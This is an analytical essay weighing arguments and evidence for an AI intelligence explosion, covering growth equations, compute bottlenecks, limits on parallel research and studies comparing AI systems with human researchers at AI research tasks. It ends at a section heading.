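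This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but not a thousandfold one. If a one-year project includes one month of unavoidable waiting, even infinitely fast thinkers would need that month, so they would finish only twelve times as fast. A delay that hardly matters to human researchers could take up nearly all of a faster researcher's schedule.

The argument can do without a better researcher if it assumes that researchers of existing skill can keep finding faster hardware, and that the work required doesn't grow as fast as their capacity to do it. The system would need skill in chip design but no special talent for improving AI software. Loosemore and Goertzel argue, as a fallback, that an AI that finds its own software too complex to improve can leave it alone and develop faster hardware. They think there is plenty of room for this, because neurons exchange signals about once a millisecond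 and they consider a thousandfold gain from silicon a conservative estimate.

### The same skill in more copies

Unlike an experienced human researcher, a trained AI can be copied. Solomonoff observed that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal but training the next would cost very little, since engineers can transfer one machine's memory to another. Loosemore and Goertzel regard copying as one of the most important mechanisms in an explosion. If one AI became a world expert in some field, its owners could immediately have a whole community of them.

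Ord sets out the relation behind this:

*L* = *C* × *A*

*L* is the total amount of AI research labour, *C* is the computing power available for research, and *A* is the AI's efficiency, or how much labour it supplies per unit of computing power. Suppose a laboratory has enough hardware to run 10,000 human-level AI researchers, and they find a way to run each one on half the computing power. The same hardware now runs 20,000, who start looking for the next halving. If the next halving takes less than twice as much labour as the last, it arrives sooner. The laboratory has bought no new chips, and no individual researcher has become more capable. Ord describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues that works this way, with AI that does research as well as a human.

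In Solomonoff's model, the population of artificial computer scientists grows because computing gets cheaper. Once there are as many of them as human ones, the cost of computing halves every two years instead of every four. The timing is surprisingly insensitive to spending. If a laboratory spends enough each year to match the human field at the initial prices, the population becomes infinite in a little under five years. With a hundredth of that budget, it still takes only about 21 years, because human researchers keep making computers cheaper until even a small budget buys many machines.

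Solomonoff recognised that such infinities usually mean the equations no longer hold. He thought the critical part was the continued exponential fall in cost, which had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He admitted to having only "a faith based on performance of the past" in the technologies that nobody had yet discovered.

Having more researchers can substitute for having better ones if a larger group of equal skill soon finds what a smaller group would have found much later. This is less certain when the researchers are copies of one AI system, because ten thousand copies may all have the same idea and overlook the same thing, while ten thousand people think differently from one another. A laboratory can give each copy a different problem, which prevents duplicated work but does not remove a blind spot they all share.

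A shortage of hardware could also slow an explosion, but Loosemore and Goertzel expect this only in its early part. If the first such AI needs a world-class supercomputer, they estimate that people could perhaps build hundreds of these machines with a massive effort, but probably not a million within a couple of years.

AI researchers could be better than their creators collectively even if none of them were better individually. If 500 people build an AI as good as their average researcher and then run 500,000 copies, the copies together will do far more research than the laboratory ever did. The creators only had to build an equal and run it many times, so doubts that people can design a machine cleverer than themselves give no reason to think this is impossible.

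### Sharing the work with people

In the scenarios so far, the AI does all the research. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly, for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. His minor examples include people using AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, to design a faster way of multiplying matrices, and to run experiments. An AI can contribute in these ways without being a good AI researcher overall.

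The work that people still do limits how much a partly automated laboratory can speed up. If people must do a tenth of the work at their usual pace and the rest takes no time, research goes ten times as fast. If they must do half, it goes only twice as fast.

*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives his definition of "crossover", a term he introduced. It is the point beyond which an AI system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by other people's work on it. The definition compares how much the system and those people contribute, not how skilled they are. A system could therefore reach crossover by doing a huge amount of mediocre research very cheaply, even if every one of its creators remained a better researcher.

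Crossover doesn't guarantee an explosion, either. If an AI takes over slightly more than half of the work and the human part stays as it is, research becomes a little more than twice as fast and then stops accelerating. The definition is also hard to apply when each side's contribution is useless without the other's. If people choose the experiments and the AI runs them, progress stops when either side stops, and it isn't obvious which of them mainly drives it.

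Research shared between people and AI could still lead to an explosion if the human part kept shrinking. If each round of research halved what only people could do, from a half of the original work to a quarter and then an eighth, the pace could double each time. This assumes that a laboratory can automate what remains about as easily as it automated the earlier work. If even one task making up 2 per cent of the original work always had to be done by people, research could never go more than fifty times as fast.

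Loosemore and Goertzel deny that a partial researcher could start an explosion. Their "one absolute prerequisite" is that an AI must become intelligent enough to understand its own design. It must also be able to think analytically and imaginatively about how to improve intelligent systems, well enough to work in an AI research laboratory and compete with the best human minds. An AI that was only bright enough to be a general household servant would not qualify. In their account, the explosion begins when a suitably qualified AI "turns up for work". The AI therefore has to match excellent human researchers but does not have to surpass them.

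Their reason is that with any lesser AI, progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly people can think, so growth would continue "as usual". This is right if people keep a large part of the work, but it doesn't show that the prerequisite is always necessary. Several specialised systems could do a laboratory's work between them, with one writing the code and another planning the experiments, even if none understood its own design. Trial and error can also improve a design that nobody understands, as evolution did. Their argument does support the weaker requirement that AI systems together be able to do nearly all the work that would otherwise wait for people.

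### Starting below human level

Chalmers's remark that the path to superintelligence "need not start at the human level" can mean two things. A system might be far below human level at most tasks but better than its creators at AI research, the one skill that matters. Or it might be a worse AI researcher than its creators but still good enough to make the next improvement. This second possibility resembles Good's "good enough" machine of 1959 and does not require any superiority over the creators.

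Chalmers offers two possible examples. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed Gödel machines, programs that would rewrite their own code whenever they could prove that the change was an improvement. When Chalmers wrote, nobody had implemented one, and he saw large practical obstacles. His other example is evolution, in which less intelligent creatures gave rise to more intelligent ones through reproduction, variation and natural selection. He sets this aside because he means a more direct kind of creation. Evolution was also extremely slow, so it shows that a chain can start at low intelligence but not that it can be explosive.

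Early attempts to make programs improve themselves were discouraging. Lenat had trouble with Eurisko, and Solomonoff mentions that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon could not get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. But both programs are more than forty years old, so their failure is weak evidence about systems that now write code and run experiments.

A chain of improvements that starts below human level can continue only if each improvement brings the next within the system's reach. The system's own work must also add something to its creators' work. If its creators are better at improving it than it is, they will probably have made the easy improvements already, and they can go on making the harder ones. A weaker researcher adds much only if it is faster, cheaper or more numerous than they are, so a self-improving system below human level would probably rely on speed and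 numbers too.

### Speed, labour and intelligence

These processes may not all count as intelligence explosions. Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion "logically independent", since either could happen without the other. He assumes that a system does not become more intelligent if speed is its only relevant change. Loosemore and Goertzel count speed as a form of intelligence, because even human-level thinking would achieve more if it happened a thousand times faster. In their example, AI scientists working at that speed could go from school physics to inventing relativity in a day. They would also accept a rise to a hundred or a thousand times human level as an explosion of sorts, even if it took a century.

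A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would reinforce each other. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two subjective years to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. If this continued, a hundredfold rise in intelligence would take 49 generations, which would fit into four calendar years. The last machine would run more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first, so the example is hardly a forecast, but it shows how a speed explosion could supply the timescale missing from the induction. Chalmers adds that even if gains in intelligence soon shrank, a modest gain combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

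Ord says that a model of rising efficiency describes "an efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labour explosion, and that modelling an actual intelligence explosion remains to be done. He considers the efficiency model something of a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI systems could at any point also research how to make themselves more intelligent, and presumably the best path involves both. But if the model exaggerates how easily efficiency improves, actual events could fall below that bound. The bound also applies only to how much research gets done. Intelligence itself might not rise at all if nobody found a way to raise it.

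A labour explosion leads to an intelligence explosion if researchers of existing skill could eventually discover how to build a more intelligent AI. If human researchers would have needed another 300 years, a thousand times as much research labour could in principle make the discovery in less than four months, although duplicated work and slow experiments would lengthen this. If researchers at the human level would never find the answer, the labour explosion would leave the world with a vast number of very fast researchers, none of them better than the people who built the first one. They might transform the rest of science, but there would be no superintelligence in Chalmers's sense.

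Whether an intelligence explosion needs an AI better than its creators at AI research depends on what is supposed to explode. Speed and research labour can grow explosively even if no individual system ever surpasses its creators as a researcher. If the explosion has to end in superintelligence, more capable systems must appear at some point, but they can come later. Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition allows for this because their chain starts with human-level AI. By contrast, Good's 1965 argument and Chalmers's third premise start with a superior system.

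A rise in intelligence would need a better researcher to begin only if the creators had already built the best AI that researchers of their skill could ever build, however many of them worked on it and for however long. AI researchers who regularly improve on their own last system have not reached that limit.

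## Why a better researcher is not enough

An AI could surpass its creators at AI research, and each of its successors could surpass its own creator, without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers, who defends the argument, gives the simplest example. In it, the first AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creators, its successor improves on it by 5 per cent, the next improves by 2.5 per cent, and each later gain is half the size of the one before.

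If the creators score 100, the first four machines score 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. Each later machine scores higher than the last, but none reaches 122. The total gain is about 21 per cent (the individual gains sum to 20 per cent, and compounding adds a little more). The series never reaches superintelligence, even though every machine in it is better than its creator.

The proportionality thesis fails in this example. The first machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its creators, so the thesis requires the best machine it can build to be at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they could build. But the creators could build a machine that scores at most 110, and their machine can build one that scores at most 115.5, which is only 1.05 times as high.

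Gains can also shrink more slowly. Suppose the first generation scores 10 per cent higher than its creators, the second 5 per cent higher than the first, the third 3.3 per cent higher than the second, and the fourth 2.5 per cent higher than the third, with the nth gain always 10/n per cent. Scores would then rise without limit, but it would take more than 600 generations to double the creators' score. Steadily shrinking gains are therefore enough to argue against an explosion, even if intelligence has no ceiling, unless the generations become extremely short.

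### The growth equation

Chalmers invented his series as an illustration, so it shows only that the gains could fade. Economists have an equation for how the gains from research change as a technology improves. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain economic growth, and Ord sets out how recent work applies it to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of the technology, here the AI's efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that rises.
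- *L* is the total amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work side by side. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is a half, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate.
- β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves.

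If the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of *A* divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, so growth slows. Jones thought economies had avoided this slowdown because better technology supported a larger population, which included more researchers.

AI offers a more direct escape. With human-level AI researchers, *L* is again *C* × *A*, computing power times efficiency. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

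d*A*/d*t* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

If the laboratory buys no new chips, *C* stays fixed. Each doubling of *A* then doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes the next ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ exceeds β. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if β is larger, *A* keeps rising but by a smaller percentage each year.

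A one-off advantage over the creators changes δ in this equation. If the AI is ten times as productive as a human researcher, everything happens ten times as fast. But λ and β stay the same, so if growth was going to slow down, it still does, after the same number of doublings.

The exponent on *A* makes an enormous difference over time. Suppose *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year, which would compound to about 65 per cent over a year if the rate stayed constant. The table shows *A* as a multiple of its starting value.

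| Years | Exponent 0.8 (λ below β) | Exponent 1.0 (λ equal to β) | Exponent 1.2 (λ above β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |

With an exponent of 1.2, *A* becomes infinite after ten years, so the figure of 100,000 comes from shortly before the equation must stop describing anything real. With an exponent of 0.8, the growth rate has fallen to about 26 per cent by the ninth year, but *A* still reaches a hundred times its starting value after about fifteen years. If *A* measured intelligence, that would be fast enough to count as "soon after" for Chalmers, who means within decades. The condition that λ exceeds β is therefore a test of whether the growth rate rises, and a technology that fails it can still improve a great deal.

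The equation also can't reproduce Chalmers's series, which levels off at 21 per cent. Ord notes that in models of this form, diminishing returns alone never halt progress. Levelling off requires returns that eventually fall faster than any fixed β allows.

Much of this literature uses the letter *r*, but for two different quantities. Ord's *r* is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their 2025 work on software-driven explosions, use *r* for the ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. Both exceed 1 in exactly the same cases, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

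### Harder ideas and the chip industry

Thorstad gives four empirical reasons to doubt that growth would be fast enough for an explosion, besides the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. One is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first.

American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad's closest example to AI is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but by the end it took eighteen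 times as much research effort to do so.

Thorstad adds that handing the research to AI will not solve this, because the difficulty comes from the problem, not the researcher. That seems right, and the equation accounts for it with a β greater than 0. But an eighteen-fold fall in productivity doesn't show that β is greater than λ.

Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the usual way to find out is to compare how fast the technology improved with how fast research effort grew. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort grew eighteen-fold, which is only about four doublings. Since the pace stayed constant, the benefit of the extra effort just cancelled the extra difficulty, so λ was about five times β.

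Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns therefore easily passes the test for accelerating growth. The chip industry lacked the feedback loop. Its products got a few million times better, but they didn't do the research, so companies had to hire people to do it. If the products had been researchers, and their number had risen in proportion to the transistors on a chip, they would have multiplied far faster than ideas got harder to find.

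This does not show that chip progress will explode once AI designs the chips. A chip company also has to build a factory for each new generation, which takes years however many designers it has. A λ that fits an eighteen-fold increase in effort may not fit a million-fold one. The drug figures are even less informative about an explosion, because a new drug doesn't help find the next one.

### Bostrom's recalcitrance

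In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom put the same question in different terms:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of it is needed to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI does the design work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially, though perhaps slowly. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to *I* squared. In Bostrom's version of this case, intelligence rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

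He infers this fall in recalcitrance from past progress. He supposes that the capacity of AI systems has been doubling every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and improvements in software, while people have put in roughly constant effort. If constant effort produces a constant percentage gain, each additional unit of capacity takes less effort as the total rises. This amounts to setting λ to 1 and β to 0 in Jones's equation, which means that researchers never duplicate work and ideas never get harder to find.

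Thorstad replies that Bostrom is wrong to treat past effort as constant, since the chip industry needed eighteen times as much of it by 2014, and wrong to treat doublings in hardware as doublings in intelligence. He concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, and that of intelligence even more so.

The correction about effort is right, but it changes Bostrom's result much less than Thorstad suggests. The effort needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold, but Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit, and a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many transistors as a doubling in 1971. The effort per additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 150,000. If the design effort came from AI and rose in proportion to its hardware, the corrected exponent would be about 1.8 instead of 2, and growth would still be explosive.

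The objection about intelligence weakens the argument more. If each doubling of hardware adds only a fixed amount to an AI's research ability, but makes new ideas harder to find by even a small fixed percentage, the rising difficulty will eventually outweigh the gains and growth will slow. A defender of the argument can answer that each doubling also doubles the number of copies that can run. The loop then depends on how well a very large number of researchers can work together.

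Bostrom has other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. If researchers first reach human-level AI by emulating a brain, they can quickly simplify the emulation so that it runs faster. They can also give an AI more to read, perhaps the whole Library of Congress, or run it on more computers. Thorstad accepts that these improvements may well happen but sees no reason to think that they would produce superintelligence. He points out that people already have the Library of Congress and that it has improved their abilities only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI might become general enough to take over its own improvement. Thorstad thinks both suggestions restate the hope behind the hypothesis, without evidence that either is likely.

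That seems fair for the single insight. An AI that takes over its own improvement is different, because it provides what the chip industry lacked. It doesn't guarantee that λ exceeds β, but without it the comparison between them would hardly matter.

### Room to improve

Thorstad's second objection is that growth faces physical constraints. The best chips have transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that scale quantum effects start to interfere. Packing more transistors into the same space risks overheating, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. By his account, many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has.

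Chalmers had considered such limits among what he calls structural obstacles, or reasons a capacity might fail to amplify itself. He lists three: human intelligence might already be close to the upper limit, people might be just short of being able to build something more intelligent than themselves, or the returns might diminish, as in his series.

He thinks the first is improbable, and against the second he points to the prospect of emulating brains and then improving on them. He also considers whether designers who improve AI step by step could get stuck at a design that no small change improves, even though better designs exist. He thinks this is less likely when a design can vary in a huge number of ways, and designers can also jump to a promising design that is quite different. He expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

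His reply on diminishing returns is much less substantial. He thinks a 10 per cent increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10 per cent. Thorstad observes that this merely restates the proportionality thesis, which leaves only the comparison between Turing and an average person to support it.

Chalmers's answer about physical limits is better, but it doesn't show how far any particular kind of AI can go. Ord distinguishes several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chip. An AI may also lack training data for some skills, especially those that people find hard to put into words. An explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, but this would rule out superintelligence only if the ceiling were not far above human level.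 We can't tell whether it is from the width of a transistor.

The speed of the feedback loop could limit an intelligence explosion before any limit on intelligence does. Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time one turn of the loop takes. Rewriting the software around an AI model may take seconds, improving the training process months, and replacing today's chip-making machines decades. The quick loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower ones keep up.

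If generation time can't fall below some minimum and each generation brings the same percentage gain, growth that was faster than exponential becomes ordinary exponential growth. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start at the pace of human research, accelerate temporarily as AI takes over, settle into a steady but much faster exponential, and finally plateau. Whether this counts as an explosion depends on how much faster growth is in the steady phase than at the human pace, and on how far it goes before the plateau.

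### More computing power, modest gains

Thorstad's third objection is that the performance of computers has risen much more slowly than their power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In the survey he cites, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and models of underground oil reservoirs. The logarithmic Elo scale accounts for much of this in chess and Go, but a similar explanation is less convincing for weather forecasts.

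Thorstad's evidence undermines the idea that faster hardware by itself will make AI steadily more intelligent. It is less relevant to a loop in which AI researchers find better methods, because an AI researcher given a thousand times more computing power might use it to invent a better method, while a forecasting program can't. The evidence also doesn't help estimate λ or β for AI research, because none of the programs it covers did AI research.

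### Computing power as a bottleneck

Thorstad's remaining objection is that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part allows. He expects bottlenecks in software, where some algorithms may already be near the best possible, and in hardware, where companies have to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity. For an explosion driven by software alone, the most obvious candidate for a bottleneck is the computing power that researchers need for experiments. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold but computing power did not grow, they could spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

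Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, written σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so enough research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed eventually achieves almost nothing.

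When σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. Whitfill and Wu report that a 2024 survey by Ege Erdil and colleagues found it possible, on imperfect and mixed evidence, that research meets this condition. When σ is below 1, an explosion on fixed computing power requires β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as AI improves. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

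The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by spending a larger share of their research budget on computing, economists infer that computing and researchers are substitutes.

In the baseline version, Whitfill and Wu measured computing power directly and estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range where computing power and labour are substitutes. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. As those models grow, a fixed amount of computing power is enough for fewer such experiments, so the price of an experiment rose even while computing got cheaper. This version's estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative,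 but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ near zero would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

The two versions give opposite answers, and the data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

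The baseline estimate is also uncertain. When they restricted the data to 2020 and later, the estimate fell to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. When they calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate fell to 0.89. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold for a software explosion to be plausible.

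Which version is right depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from models a thousandth of the size, a fixed amount of computing power allows many useful experiments. But extra researchers will soon have nothing to do if many improvements that work in small models fail in large ones. A laboratory could test this directly by recording how often small-scale results also hold at large scale, which would probably be more informative than another study of wages and chip prices.

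### When computing power grows too

A shortage of computing power is a problem only while computing power stays fixed. Better AI might also design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. Suppose each time *A* doubles, these effects produce half a doubling of *C*. Research labour then grows by one and a half doublings for every doubling of *A*, and the condition for accelerating growth loosens from λ > β to 1.5λ > β.

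*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with two kinds of feedback. In the technological kind, research in one sector makes researchers in other sectors more productive. In the economic kind, higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of the two overcomes diminishing returns. In a simple simulation matched to trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors led to a mathematical singularity within six years.

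They add that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. A critic who expects bottlenecks will usually deny that it will, because a bottleneck is often a task that nobody has automated. The model is more useful for showing that an objection about software alone is not enough. Even if β exceeds λ in software research, the loops through chips and money may make up the difference.

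Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at roughly 50 per cent for software improvements, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgements based on qualitative reasons and on mathematical work by two of Davidson's co-authors, so they are hardly independent support for the model. One problem, such as a low λ, could weaken all three loops, so it would also be a mistake to multiply their odds of failure and conclude that at least one is almost certain to work.

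The feedback loops that are more likely to produce an intelligence explosion are also slower. A laboratory can install new software in an afternoon, but building a chip factory takes years. An explosion that depends on new factories would therefore give people much more warning than one that happens inside a data centre.

In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research and development would speed up that transformation but might not produce it by itself. They study the growth of the whole economy, though, and AI could become far more capable some time before economic output reflected it.

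### Too many researchers to use at once

All of these models treat λ as a constant, so if doubling the number of researchers from 500 to 1,000 speeds up research by 50 per cent, doubling it from a billion to two billion does too. Trammell thinks this is implausible. He imagines a team of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find the improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

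AI research also has steps like this. In every training run, some calculations have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs at once without making any single run shorter. A million AI researchers also need a million useful things to do, and some way to learn from one another's results. Trammell calls the means of dividing up and recombining work "parallelization technology". His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project. This technology limits how many researchers a project can use at any given time, and raising the limit itself requires research.

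The outcome then depends on how quickly the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the standard result still holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

This makes the historical comparison between progress and research effort less useful to defenders of an explosion than to critics. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, a loop on fixed inputs won't explode in Trammell's model either. If software has improved faster, the loop may or may not explode, because nobody knows how well far more researchers could work together. The figures from the chip industry have the same weakness.

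Trammell nevertheless thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their notes instantly, so switching to them may bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can work together. Each AI may also become more intelligent, a gain that doesn't depend on how many there are. Hardly anyone has studied how many AI agents can usefully work together. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to make a small language model train more efficiently. The results would show at what point extra agents stop helping, and how much that limit changes with better coordination.

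### Local evidence

Thorstad calls the Turing example local evidence because it comes from one unusually favourable period. In the first years of computing, researchers had not yet made the easy discoveries or run short of resources, so large returns then are compatible with small returns later. Critics of the intelligence explosion can therefore accept that the thesis was true in Turing's time.

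The complaint also applies to the critics' own evidence. Forty years of chip research and ten years of spending by AI companies cover longer stretches of the curve, but still only part of it, and people did nearly all of the work. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve, measurements over part of it can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster growth elsewhere can offset slow growth in one place. He would count accelerating returns as limited evidence for an explosion and diminishing returns as limited evidence against one. He would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling over time, and at how far generation time can shrink.

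Even with the right equation, small measurement errors matter. In the example that began with 50 per cent growth, an exponent of 0.8 leads to a 3.7-fold rise after three years and a 25-fold rise after nine. An exponent of 1.2 leads to a 5.9-fold rise after three years and a 100,000-fold rise after nine. A company that could measure its AI's efficiency only to within 30 per cent might not be able to tell after three years which path it was on.

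## How AI systems compare with their creators at AI research

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems could outperform skilled people at some AI research tasks, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reported a system that could do all of AI research without the company's staff. The systems did best on tasks where a computer could score each attempt. Most of the figures come from these two companies, which sell the systems they are measuring, and the groups of people compared with AI vary widely from one figure to another.

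### Tasks with a score

When Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

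The task tests a skill that contributes directly to the loop, because faster training code lets a laboratory train more models on the same chips. But the comparison is with one person working for at most a day, and it doesn't show how far that person would get in a month. Anthropic also warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so it doesn't measure a real-world training speedup. A laboratory's engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains their largest models, so Mythos Preview would find far less to improve there.

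Another Anthropic experiment used an open research problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker model is available to supervise it. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, built agents that proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared what they found. A method's score was the share it recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent in a week, and the agents recovered 97 per cent.

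However, the agents worked 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week put in about 80. The experiment shows that many hours of AI labour can beat fewer hours of human labour, which is what a labour explosion requires, but it does not show that an agent was a better researcher than a person per hour worked. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring method, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

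In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared agents with a larger group of people. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small AI models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score. The score was the share of the gap between the original model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that the method closed. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

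The 28 human researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Anthropic warns against treating this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test their ideas and improve them. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On deception, six researchers' proposals closed 20 per cent of the gap on average, while Claude closed 85 per cent. But Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, so much of the apparent difference comes from comparing Claude's best attempt with the average of people's single attempts. Chen and colleagues add that researchers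 at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

The study is more informative about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and a human researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the chips they used for training, while a researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200. If agents can keep finding methods this good at these prices, a laboratory can afford to run many agents, even if none is better than a good human researcher.

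Chen and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether copies of one AI all have the same idea. When the agents worked on stopping models from agreeing with whatever users believe, 98 per cent of their methods relied on the same published technique. Scores still rose, and variety in the methods did not correlate with better results. The agents also did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction. But these were well-studied problems with established benchmarks, and a good method had often already been published. Copies that think alike are likely to do worse on a problem for which nobody has published a good method.

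In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65 per cent of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A system can therefore help to improve a more capable one. But the test does not show that the stronger model became better at AI research, which the feedback loop requires.

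### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. Its staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

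This test comes closer than most to comparing an AI with its creators, because the people in it are Anthropic's own researchers. But it compared the models' suggestions with some of the researchers' worst decisions. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every research decision resembled one set or the other, Mythos Preview would do better than the researchers overall only if at least two thirds of their decisions were poor ones. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that each model improves on the last than that the models outperform people.

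### Whole projects

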